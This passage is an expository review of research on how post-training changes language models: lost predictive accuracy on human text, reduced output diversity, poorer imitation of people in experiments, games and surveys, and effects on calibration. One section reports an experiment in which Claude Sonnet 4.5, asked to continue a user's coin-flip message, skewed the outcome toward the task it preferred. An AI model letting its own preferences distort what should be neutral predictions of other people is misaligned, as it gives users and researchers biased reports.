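Evidence from other tasks suggests that post-training can stop a model's answers from reflecting information the model still holds. *Represented but misread* compared six open base models with their post-trained versions on whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the network's internal values, separated the two kinds of text well. The models' own answers separated them poorly, and post-training made those answers less sensitive to the difference on average. In the two models with checkpoints for each stage, this drop occurred during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). But on a different task, judging whether negated statements are true, post-training fixed the poor answers of several base models, while probes could distinguish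 true statements from false ones almost perfectly both before and after post-training.

So post-training can change how a model uses information without erasing it, and the change can help or hurt. The study tested how models answer questions, not how they continue documents. Its results make it plausible that some of the lost predictive ability can be recovered, but they don't show how much.

### Where the probability goes

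If a tuned model gives less probability to text that people wrote, most of that probability goes to its own writing instead. Li and colleagues had models continue prompts from a range of datasets and recorded the probability each model gave to its most likely token at every step. An RLHF model gave that token an average probability of nearly 0.9 on its own text. Base models averaged well below 0.7 on both their own text and human text.

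They also counted how many tokens in the vocabulary received a probability above 10⁻⁸. On their own text, the RLHF models had far fewer such tokens than the base models did, but on human text they had slightly more. Once an RLHF model has begun an answer, it assigns nearly all the probability to a single token at each step. On someone else's text, its probabilities are about as spread out as a base model's but less accurate.

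This only partly fits the idea that one network could keep two distributions, a narrow one for answering and a broad one for predicting documents. The tuned models did switch between the two, but their broad distribution was worse than the original.

More recent models show the same contrast. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared seven base models, including Qwen3 8B and 14B, with their instruction-tuned versions on dialogue, mostly messages from human users. The tuned models had very low perplexity on their own outputs and markedly higher perplexity on human messages, while the base models had about the same perplexity on both.

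Kang and colleagues take this near-equality as a sign that base models estimate human language faithfully. It is necessary for that but not sufficient, because a model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would also score equally on its own text and on human text, despite being a useless predictor. The tuned models' higher perplexity on human messages is more direct evidence, but the prompts differed. The base models received a plain transcript, while the tuned models also received an instruction to play the user.

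Comparing a base model with a finished assistant doesn't show which stage of training narrowed the model's predictions. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured the narrowing after each stage in Zephyr, an assistant built on Mistral 7B with SFT and then DPO. As each model wrote its own answers, Liu calculated the entropy of the next-token distribution from the ten most likely tokens. Entropy fell from 1.18 in the base model to 1.06 after SFT and 0.78 after DPO, equivalent to an even choice among 3.2, 2.9 and 2.2 tokens. DPO therefore accounted for most of the narrowing in this model.

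### Shared phrases and anchor spans

When the most likely token has a probability of 0.9, whole phrases recur across answers. If every token in a ten-token phrase has that probability, about 35% of the answers that reach the start of the phrase will reproduce all of it. If each token's probability is 0.7, fewer than 3% will.

Li and colleagues measured the repetition by generating 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts. To rule out the possibility that RLHF models repeat phrases merely because their outputs are less varied in general, they adjusted the nucleus sampling cutoff. With the cutoff at 0.9 for both 70B models, 81% of the four-token sequences in the base model's answers were unique, compared with 44% for the RLHF model. Lowering the base model's cutoff to 0.7 reduced its share to 49%, so they compared the base model at 0.7 with the RLHF model at 0.9.

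The RLHF model still repeated phrases across its answers far more than the base model did. On average, its most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60% of the answers to a prompt, almost twice the base model's share. About a quarter of its answers shared a phrase of 25 tokens, roughly a full sentence. Its answers varied mostly in the text between the repeated phrases.

The sampling method inflates these figures somewhat. At a setting of 0.9, it discards every alternative to a token with a probability of 0.9 or more, so a run of such tokens appears word for word in every answer that reaches it. But the base model's setting of 0.7 removes even more alternatives, so sampling doesn't explain why the RLHF model repeated more.

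Counting exact phrases misses passages that differ by one word and ignores the order in which phrases occur, so Li and colleagues also aligned the 100 answers to each prompt with MAFFT, which biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. MAFFT inserts gaps so that matching stretches line up even when some answers contain extra words. They dropped positions that fewer than five answers shared, then calculated how often pairs of answers matched at each remaining position. The RLHF answers overlapped more throughout, especially at the beginning and the end.

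They picked out anchor spans, which are stretches of at least 30 characters that appear at the same aligned position in at least 20% of the answers. When the 70B RLHF model explained gene editing with CRISPR, its answers contained the same spans in the same order, with varying text in between. The base model's answers to that prompt had no common spans.

### Do the repeated phrases show planning?

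If anchor spans serve as an outline, the model's internal state should contain information about tokens further ahead. Li and colleagues tested this by training linear probes on the internal state of Llama 2 7B at layer 28 of 32 to predict the token one, two or three places after the model's next token. They used 100,000 tokens each from a general text dataset and a chat dataset. The probes predicted the RLHF model's future tokens more accurately than the base model's.

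This does not show that the RLHF model plans. Li and colleagues attribute the result to the RLHF model's more predictable output, and predictable text is easier to forecast from any starting point. After the words "on the other", a probe can guess "hand" and the comma after it from common usage, even if the model has no plan for the paragraph. A range of three tokens is also too short to reveal an outline of a whole answer. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but the network may not use it. A more direct test would be to change the internal state early in an answer and check whether a later anchor span also changes.

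The probes also had to predict each model's future tokens from the other model's states. They did better with the base model's states than with the RLHF model's. Li and colleagues suggest that the RLHF model may have kept only a subset of the information in the base model. This is possible, and it fits the mathematical description of reward training as reweighting the starting distribution. But the two probes were predicting different texts, and the RLHF model's text was already easier to predict. Comparing both models' states on the same text would be fairer.

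The overlap at the end of the answers is more suggestive of planning, because answers that diverged in the middle returned to the same wording. But a model that had learned to close with a standard summary would produce the same overlap even if it had not planned its answer. The shared spans show that the RLHF model's answers have a common structure, but not whether the model represents that structure before writing it.

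### Which stage removes variety?

Li and colleagues compared base models with finished assistants. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* used the public checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B to follow the change through each stage. It covered 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code and stories, with 16 outputs per prompt. A separate program turned each output into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the diversity score was the average distance between pairs of these lists. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's score.

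| Olmo 3 7B version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (chat) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the lost variety came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The Think version's reasoning traces came from only two other models, and next-token training on such a narrow source produces a narrow distribution. The reinforcement learning stage removed little variety on average and restored some in the Think version. In the Instruct version, however, it removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

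The RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT and DPO, are the best available test of reward training alone. They kept 93% of the variety, but this may be partly because the training had so little effect on them. They answered between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

The other two versions aren't fully independent of each other, since developers began the Instruct model's SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. The −38 for Instruct therefore reflects two rounds of fine-tuning, the second of which restored part of what the first had removed. All the models ran at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens. At its recommended temperature of 1.0, the base model would probably have produced more varied outputs, and the measured losses would have been larger.

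Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To separate these out, the study repeated the measurement on correct outputs only. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% of the drop remained among correct answers. The share was 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on one coding test and under 10% on another, HumanEval, where most of what disappeared was faulty programs. Losing those programs helps someone who wants working code, but it still hurts text prediction, because real documents contain faulty programs too.

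The Olmo 3 models also showed a different kind of repetition from what Li and colleagues saw in Llama 2. Their outputs became more alike in meaning, while their wording stayed as varied or became more varied. On creative writing prompts, the Think version's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of the rise in the wording score may reflect the base model's tendency to repeat itself at low temperatures. A search for shared ten-token phrases, like the one done on Llama 2, could still miss much of the loss of variety in a newer model.

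Liu groups answers by how much their spelling overlaps and attributes the loss of variety to DPO. The main measure is the share of questions for which all ten sampled answers fall into a single group. In Zephyr, this share rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. But the average number of groups fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after DPO, so by this measure the two stages reduced variety about equally. In Tulu 3, a more recent assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B, the average fell from 9.46 to 9.02 during SFT, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and RLVR. The effect of DPO on variety therefore depends on the data and on the state of the model when DPO begins.

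### Uncertainty estimates from repeated answers

A loss of variety in a model's answers matters to anyone who uses that variety to judge whether the model is reliable. One common method is to ask the model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups. If the answers differ widely, the model is probably uncertain. But after post-training, a model may give the same wrong answer every time, which this method would score as high confidence.

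Liu drew ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. The entropy is then zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can't be used to distinguish errors from correct answers. This ability is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. On these questions the method's AUROC is exactly 0.5, the same as chance, because every answer gets the same score.

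The average entropy of the next-token probabilities, which needs only one answer, scored 0.60 on the same questions, slightly better than chance. On the remaining questions, where the answers varied, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.57 for repeated answers and 0.59 for token entropy. On GSM8K, token entropy scored 0.72, but counting the tokens in the answer scored 0.85, because the model tended to write more when it was going wrong. Token probabilities keep some information that repeated answers lose, but they are a weak guide on factual questions.

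On the first 200 questions, all ten answers fell into one group for 1.0% of questions with the Qwen3 14B base model and for 28.5% with the instruction-tuned version. The average number of groups was 9.3 for the base model and 3.6 for the tuned one. Some of the base model's variety may come from off-topic answers, although Liu inspected the answers and describes them as factually meaningful.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Liu works alone and used compressed 4-bit versions of the models. In a 50-question test, 32% of questions produced a single group when answers were limited to 40 tokens, compared with 10% at 100 tokens and 8% at 200. Longer answers have more room to differ in wording, so part of that drop reflects wording rather than meaning. The share also varied between assistants, from 28.5% for Qwen3 14B to 1.0% for Mistral 7B, with Llama 3.2 3B at 5.5%.

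Liu's check on the grouping method is also inconsistent. Two answers go into the same group if their overlap reaches a threshold. A higher threshold can only split groups, so fewer questions should have all their answers in one group. But Liu reports that the share of such questions rises from 28% at a threshold of 0.3 to 55% at 0.5, which can't be right as described. The comparison between the base and tuned versions of Qwen3 uses one threshold for both and doesn't depend on these figures, but the headline figure of 40% deserves caution.

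### Formatting and bundled training stages

Most assistants take their input in a chat template, a set of markers that shows where each turn begins and ends. A bare news article has no such markers, so a tuned model may predict it badly because the input is unfamiliar. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, offers this explanation for a slight rise in perplexity after instruction tuning but doesn't test it separately. A test could measure how well the tuned model predicts the same article on its own, inside the template, and after an instruction to continue a document. If the instruction restored most of the base model's accuracy, the tuned model would still have the ability, and users could access it with a prompt.

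Formatting also complicates comparisons of variety. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) prompts four checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, from the base model to the final RLVR version. The base model receives the prompt as plain text, and the others receive it in their chat template. This matches how people use the models, but any difference between the base model and the SFT model then combines the effects of training and the template. Comparisons among the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints avoid this problem.

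A larger problem for the original claim is that the tuned models Li and colleagues compared had been through both SFT and reward training, so either could have raised perplexity. SFT removed most of the variety in Olmo 3's outputs, which makes it a plausible cause, but a model could write very similar answers to every prompt and still predict news articles well. Measuring the perplexity of the Olmo 3 base, SFT, DPO and RL-Zero checkpoints on plain documents would show which stage harms prediction.

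*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) tracked perplexity during RLVR alone, on problems with checkable answers, using 16 sampled solutions for each test problem. As training went on, the tuned model's solutions became increasingly probable under the base model, while the base model's original solutions, correct or not, became less probable under the tuned model. The mathematics of the KL penalty predicts this asymmetry. Reward training can therefore make a model worse at predicting some text even without SFT. However, the text here was a base model's solutions to mathematics problems, and the result may not apply to books or news.

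Nearly all of these findings also come from a single training run for each recipe. Li and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the training with different random seeds would have cost too much. The difference between Zephyr and Tulu 3 could come from the preference data, the training settings, the added RLVR stage or partly from chance, and one run of each isn't enough to separate these causes.

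Outsiders also cannot make the same comparison on the strongest models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the base models behind their flagship systems. The largest pair that Li and colleagues tested had 70 billion parameters, and the largest in the newer comparison by Kang and colleagues had 24 billion. In the Shannon Game, the 70B model kept its correct first guesses much better than the 7B model did. This may mean that larger models lose less predictive ability, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two sizes in one old model family.

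## Does post-training make a model worse at imitating people?

Perplexity on news articles and web pages is a rough measure of how well a model predicts people, because those texts also contain formatting, dates and stock phrases. Psychology experiments are a more direct test. Participants press one of a few keys or give a short answer, so a model's writing style has little effect on its score. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind so far, in which base models predicted people slightly better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. Studies of games and opinion surveys partly agree, but post-trained models do better on some of the tasks in those studies.

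### Predicting choices in psychology experiments

Binz and colleagues asked researchers to contribute data from behavioural experiments and built a dataset, Psych-201, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. The dataset stores each person's session as a plain-text transcript with the instructions, everything the person saw and every response. In one experiment, participants see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk", and press E if the string is an English word and R if it isn't.

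The model reads the transcript up to a person's response and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Its score is −log of the probability it gave to the person's actual response. This is the pretraining loss, counted only on people's responses. Knowing the right answer isn't enough to score well, because the model also has to predict people's mistakes. If 30% of people mistake "bunkpunk" for a word, the best forecast gives E, the response for "word", a probability of 0.3. The Qwen2.5 72B base model did best overall, with an average loss of 1.557, which is equivalent to giving each response a probability of 21%.

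Binz and colleagues measured the effect of post-training by calculating Cohen's d for each experiment and averaging the results. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual values vary. Post-trained models in the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families had higher losses than their base models. The average d was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training on images.

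These effects are small. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, and if losses followed a bell curve, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen loss from the tuned model was higher than one from the base model 53% of the time. But the effects are consistent, appearing in all three families and in every area of psychology the study covers. They may also understate how much post-training worsens prediction, because d is divided by the standard deviation, which includes variation unrelated to post-training from human responses that are hard for any model to predict.

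The prompt format doesn't explain the gap. Binz and colleagues gave all models the plain transcript in their main tests. When they put the transcript in each tuned model's own chat template, the tuned models did worse, especially in the Qwen3 family.

Post-training may also make models worse at imitating people by making them more deterministic, but this can't be the whole cause. Sharper probabilities could raise the loss, but, as in the Shannon Game test, they wouldn't change which response a model ranks first, so its accuracy would stay the same. Binz and colleagues found that accuracy also fell on experiments with a fixed set of options, so post-training must have changed which response the models rank first in some cases.

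The gap has also grown with each Qwen generation. For the instruction-tuned models, d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones did. The assistants may have improved more slowly than the base models. This trend comes from only one developer's models.

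The gaps were largest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models are good at psycholinguistic tasks because they are models of human language. They also suggest that training a model to reason correctly overwrites the human shortcuts and biases it had learned. Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test them.

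### Games, and where post-trained models win

If post-training makes a model predict what people should do instead of what they do, its predictions should be accurate when people behave roughly as theory recommends and inaccurate when they don't. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested this in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, using 120 pairs of base and post-trained models and 10,050 human decisions from games with several rounds. The players bargained over money, negotiated prices, decided whether to trust a seller, or played the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coordination game.

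A model's predictions for each decision were the probabilities it gave to words such as "accept" and "reject", rescaled to add up to 1. The model whose predictions had the higher correlation with what people did won the comparison. Base models won 213 of 235.

The result was different for decisions without a history:

| Task | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
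| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In one-shot games, people's choices correlated fairly well (0.62) with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The post-trained models' predictions correlated more strongly with the equilibrium than the base models' did, averaging 0.41 against 0.28. In repeated games, people also react to earlier rounds. Someone might reject a reasonable offer because the previous one was insulting, and a model that tends to predict the sensible choice would miss this.

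The same reversal seems to happen within a single game. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. Post-trained models also led in the first round of negotiation (39 to 33) and of the game about trusting a seller (30 to 23), but those margins are small enough to be due to chance.

Base models kept their advantage when the instructions changed. Shapira and colleagues tried ten versions of the prompt in bargaining and negotiation, including one that told the model to predict what a human would do and one that told it to be selfish. Base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. They also won about five times as often as post-trained models whether both received the same plain text or both received the chat template.

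Win counts don't show how large the differences were. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation was substantial, at 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for models of 14 billion or more. The counts also leave out many of the 480 possible comparisons (120 pairs in four types of game), because Shapira and colleagues excluded pairs if either model gave too little probability to the decision words or if both predicted people poorly. Base models won under every exclusion threshold they tried. The people in these games were playing against language models, though most didn't know it, so the results may not fully apply to games between humans.

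The lottery result appears to contradict Binz and colleagues, who found that post-training hurt prediction in every area, including risky choice. One likely reason is that a Psych-201 transcript includes the person's earlier choices, while the lottery study presented each problem with no history. The two measures, correlation and log loss, also differ in how they treat overconfidence. Suppose that people choose an option 55%, 65% and 80% of the time in three problems, and a model predicts 80%, 95% and 99.9%. The correlation is 0.92, although all three predictions are far too confident and would have a poor log loss. Post-trained models can therefore score higher on correlation without matching how often people make each choice.

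Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training can't simply have erased knowledge of human behaviour, because post-trained models would then predict people worse than base models in every setting. Their results rule out a uniform loss, but they don't show that knowledge of repeated games survives. A model could have forgotten how people retaliate while becoming better at textbook games. Asking the same model about people in two different ways gives stronger evidence that knowledge can survive.

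### Answering as a person or describing a population

Suppose 60% of Americans agree with a statement. A model can output the correct percentage when asked for it, but if a researcher prompts it 100 times to answer as an American, all 100 answers may be "agree", because that is the most likely answer each time. To simulate a survey, researchers need about 60 answers that agree and 40 that don't.

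Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, call these two tasks emulation and estimation. In emulation, the model answers as one person at a time and the researcher counts the answers. In estimation, the model states the percentages directly. The researchers tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 questions about economic issues from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. The models imitated the general public and six groups, including Democrats, Protestants and people with high incomes.

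For emulation, each model wrote 100 free-text answers to each question without seeing the options. Another language model then matched each answer to an option. The base models received the start of an interview, while the post-trained models received an instruction to simulate a participant. The error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the model's and the public's share for each option. It equals the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the survey. These are the average errors for the largest pair:

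| Model | Emulation error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.271 | 0.271 |

The post-trained model was better at stating the distribution but much worse at producing it. About 43% of its simulated answers would have had to change to match the survey, compared with 18.5% of the shares it stated. A test of what post-training damages would therefore have greatly underestimated the model's information about public opinion if it had used only simulated answers.

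The base model's emulation was better, but by this measure it was still no better than giving every option the same share. On a measure that takes the order of the options into account, its error was 0.443, compared with 0.582 for equal shares, so its wrong answers tended to be close to the right ones.

All three base models beat their post-trained versions at emulation. The post-trained models did better at estimation in the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter pairs, but the 7-billion pair was nearly tied, with errors of 0.278 for the base model and 0.285 for the post-trained one. Three pairs and one survey topic are too few to show how general the pattern is. The survey was also several years older than much of the models' training text, and the model that sorted the answers agreed with a human annotator only 74% of the time.

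This distinction helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 models on 20 datasets of human judgments and choices. A score of 100 means a perfect match with the distribution of human answers, and 0 means no improvement over giving every answer an equal share. The post-trained Qwen2.5 72B scored higher than its base model at simulating people (27.6 versus 13.3), but the researchers asked post-trained models to state percentages and read base models' token probabilities. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of post-training with the difference between estimation and something closer to emulation. The researchers chose this method because post-trained models did much better when they stated percentages than when their token probabilities were read, which fits the later results.

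*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests models' knowledge of real-world distributions, also suggests that post-training usually preserves this knowledge. In all six model families tested, the post-trained version matched or beat its base model overall, although some DeepSeek and Gemma 3 models did worse on individual tasks.

For a multiple-choice survey, a researcher can easily work around the problem by asking a post-trained model what percentage of people would choose each answer, then using ordinary software to draw answers in those proportions. This is much harder for interviews or online discussions, because they have no fixed list of answers and each reply depends on the previous ones.

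Describing the person to the model is a common way to get more realistic answers, but the results are mixed. In the Pew questions, the base models' simulated groups differed from one another about 70% as much as the real groups did, while the post-trained models roughly doubled the differences. Binz and colleagues put details such as age, gender, nationality and education before each person's transcript, which barely changed how well the models predicted that individual's responses (d between −0.02 and 0.02). This may be partly because the transcript already contains the person's earlier responses, which could predict their next choice better than their age does.

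### One character, or less randomness?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, offers a possible reason why post-trained models know how people answer but don't answer like them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah compare a base model to an author who can write many characters. In their account, post-training develops one of these characters, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with. They find this a useful account of how AI assistants behave but are unsure how complete it is.

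They don't test the idea on surveys, but Grief-Albert and colleagues use it to explain their own results. They suggest that when a post-trained model answers as a Republican, it may be producing the Assistant's imitation of a Republican. A base model can draw on the many Republicans in its training text, while the Assistant's imitation comes from a single character and varies less. A request to state the percentages is an ordinary factual question, which the Assistant is trained to answer well.

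Grief-Albert and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation that doesn't involve a character, in which post-training concentrates probability on fewer answers. This would also make simulated people too similar, and it could explain why the post-trained models exaggerated differences between groups. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement. Squaring the probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing, then rescaling them so they sum to 100%, changes these figures to 69% and 31%. The gap grows from 20 points to 38, even though the model has no stereotype of either group.

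Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agree and made them worse where opinions are divided. They split the effect into a gain from following instructions better and a loss from giving less varied answers. The loss is small when nearly everyone chooses the same answer but large when people are evenly split.

But narrowing doesn't explain why accuracy fell on Psych-201, or why predictions in one-shot games moved towards the equilibrium. An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows an even clearer change in direction. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, and had the model continue the user's text to say how the coin landed. In one version, heads meant a dice problem and tails meant writing code to help poison a city's water supply. The model gave heads a probability of 88%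 and tails 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it consistently gave a higher probability to the outcome that led to the task the Assistant prefers, while its base model usually gave each side about 50%.

Narrowing alone can't explain this preference, because a fair coin has no most likely side for post-training to exaggerate. The result also concerns the user's words, which developers don't normally train the model to write. This supports the idea that the Assistant's traits can affect how a model predicts other people. But the experiment covers only one model, and its base version isn't public.

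Another explanation requires neither a character nor uniform narrowing. Reward training makes each answer more or less likely according to its reward, as the mathematics of the KL penalty shows. If raters prefer fair and cooperative answers, those answers gain probability and retaliation loses it, which can change the most likely response. Shapira and colleagues favour this explanation for their results. It may be compatible with the persona account, since the network could make these answers more likely by developing a fair-minded Assistant.

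Other evidence suggests that post-training doesn't completely replace the base model's range of characters. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without chat formatting, the model continued the request as if it were part of a programming file, much as a base model might. *The Assistant Axis*, a 2026 paper on how models represent characters internally, concludes that post-training moves a model towards one region of its range of characters but ties it there only loosely. If so, a suitable prompt or a change to the model's internal state might recover more varied imitations. More random sampling didn't do so in the Pew experiment. At a temperature of 1.5, the post-trained models still repeated themselves, with 8 to 14 times as much overlap in word pairs between their answers as the base models.

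Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest two ways to distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could find the stage of post-training at which the variety disappears, and check whether a model's imitations of different groups all pass through the same internal representations. Shared representations would support the persona account.

### Fine-tuning on human choices

Further training can also make a model better at predicting people. *Centaur* (2024), by several of the researchers who later built Psych-201, describes a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, an earlier dataset of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The researchers used SFT, computed the loss only on the human responses, and trained a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged.

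Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on Psych-201 tasks that weren't in its training data. It predicted people better than before fine-tuning, with an average d of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. The gain was more than twice the average loss from instruction tuning, although the standard error leaves a plausible range of about 0.08 to 0.48. Post-training therefore doesn't have to make a model worse at imitating people, and its effect depends partly on what the model learns to produce.

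But Centaur's training, like all SFT, is still text prediction. Centaur shows that developers can fine-tune a model to predict people better, but it doesn't show that they can train a model on rewards without making it worse at predicting people. Centaur also isn't a general assistant, so it doesn't show that a single model can be good at both predicting people and assisting users.

It is also uncertain how far the improvement extends. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models in the same way, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters. On new participants in familiar experiments, fine-tuning reduced the average loss of the eight Qwen and Llama models by 0.188. The smallest Qwen model improved from 0.731 to 0.528, equivalent to raising the probability of each response from 48% to 59%. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three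 of the 14 models beat Qwen3 14B, the best base model without fine-tuning. Most of the 14 had far fewer parameters than Qwen3 14B, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning made them worse. It does show that training on 160 experiments didn't make up for a weak base model when the task was new.

Models like Centaur kept much of their accuracy when researchers removed the task instructions or left only the choices, so critics have also argued that these models rely on shortcuts, such as repeating patterns in a person's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet tested this by replacing the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders. This removed about 76% of what the models had gained from training and pushed them below chance, so past choices alone can't explain their accuracy. Some of the drop may have occurred, though, because the placeholders were unlike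 anything in the training data.

None of this requires Centaur to think like a person. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines the stronger claim that Centaur's predictions make it a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. Oh and Gobet reject that interpretation of their own models, which they treat as estimates of how much of human behaviour can be predicted. Binz and colleagues leave it to future work to find post-training methods that produce a useful assistant and keep the base model's ability to predict people.

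## What does post-training do to a model's calibration?

A language model can predict whether its own answers are right. Base models are well calibrated on short questions, and post-trained models are usually worse. How much worse depends heavily on what researchers count as confidence, because the same model can look well calibrated by one measure and badly by another.

### Ways to measure confidence

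The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. This is simple when the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test. For longer answers, researchers either multiply the token probabilities or take their geometric mean, which can give very different results. If each token in a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.95, the product is about 0.60 and the geometric mean is 0.95. Token probabilities also depend on wording. A model might assign nearly all its probability to answers that name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but split it among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra".

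Researchers can avoid the problem of wording by measuring agreement among samples. They group repeated answers by meaning and use the largest group's share as the confidence, instead of the entropy. If 35 of 50 answers mean Canberra, the confidence is 70%.

A model can also state its confidence as a number or a phrase such as "somewhat high". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that stated confidence matters most to users, who see the text of an answer but not the probabilities behind it. Without special training, models tend to state only a few values. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), these values separate right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities do. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that before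 calibration training, a model gave mostly high values to both right and wrong answers, even though its internal state seemed to contain information that could tell them apart.

Another method, called P(True), is to show the model an answer, ask whether it is true and read the probability the model assigns to the word "true". Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared P(True) with stated confidence on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They showed each model the four options in turn and asked how confident it was in each. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for two of their six pairs of models.

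| Model | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, post-trained | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 4B, post-trained | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

The Gemma base model is almost perfectly calibrated on P(True) and very poorly calibrated on the percentages it states. But its P(True) confidence was no more useful than that of a program that answered "25%" every time. One option in four is right, so that program would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875, and Gemma's Brier score on P(True) was 0.188. The Llama base model scored 0.099, so its confidence helped separate right options from wrong ones.

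### Why next-token training should lead to calibration

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains how calibration could emerge from pretraining, even though the pretraining loss has no term for whether an answer is correct or how often a model's samples agree. In their theory, a model's confidence is how often its samples agree.

Suppose there are many questions on which a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right for only 60% of the questions. The model could lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every wording of the common answer by 0.86 and the probability of everything else by 1.33. The common answer would then have a probability of 60%. The different wordings keep their odds relative to one another, so the change in loss depends only on the two totals. Their contribution to the average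 loss falls from

−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 = 0.696

to

−0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 = 0.673.

A simple rule could therefore always lower a miscalibrated model's loss. The rule uses only the model's confidence and changes only the total probability of the most common answer. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove the reverse, so a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such rule would lower its loss. The proof assumes a loss based on a proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic score.

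Training won't necessarily achieve this reduction. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining removes any error that the network could easily learn to correct. Earlier work proved something similar for a simpler setting, but nobody has proved it for real language models. The assumption is plausible because developers train base models on huge amounts of text and closely monitor the loss on new text. However, correcting an error of 10 percentage points lowers the loss by only 0.023 per answer in the example, and correcting an error of 2 points would lower it by less than 0.001. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect rough calibration than perfect calibration.

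A language model also has to make the correction one token at a time, starting before it has written any of the answer. Suppose that 70% of a model's answers about Australia would mean Canberra and the rest would mean Sydney, and that the correction should change these shares to 60% and 40%. If the first token is "Canberra", the answer is settled, so the model should multiply that token's probability by 0.86. For "Sydney", the factor is 1.33. Either answer could start with "The". If 70% of the answers that start with it name Canberra, its factor is 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 1.33, or 1, so its probability doesn't change and the correction has to come later in the sentence.

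To apply the right factor, the network needs to estimate at each point how likely its own answer is to end up as Canberra, but it doesn't need to determine whether Canberra is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if this probability is available inside the network, a small extra computation can produce the corrected next-token probabilities.

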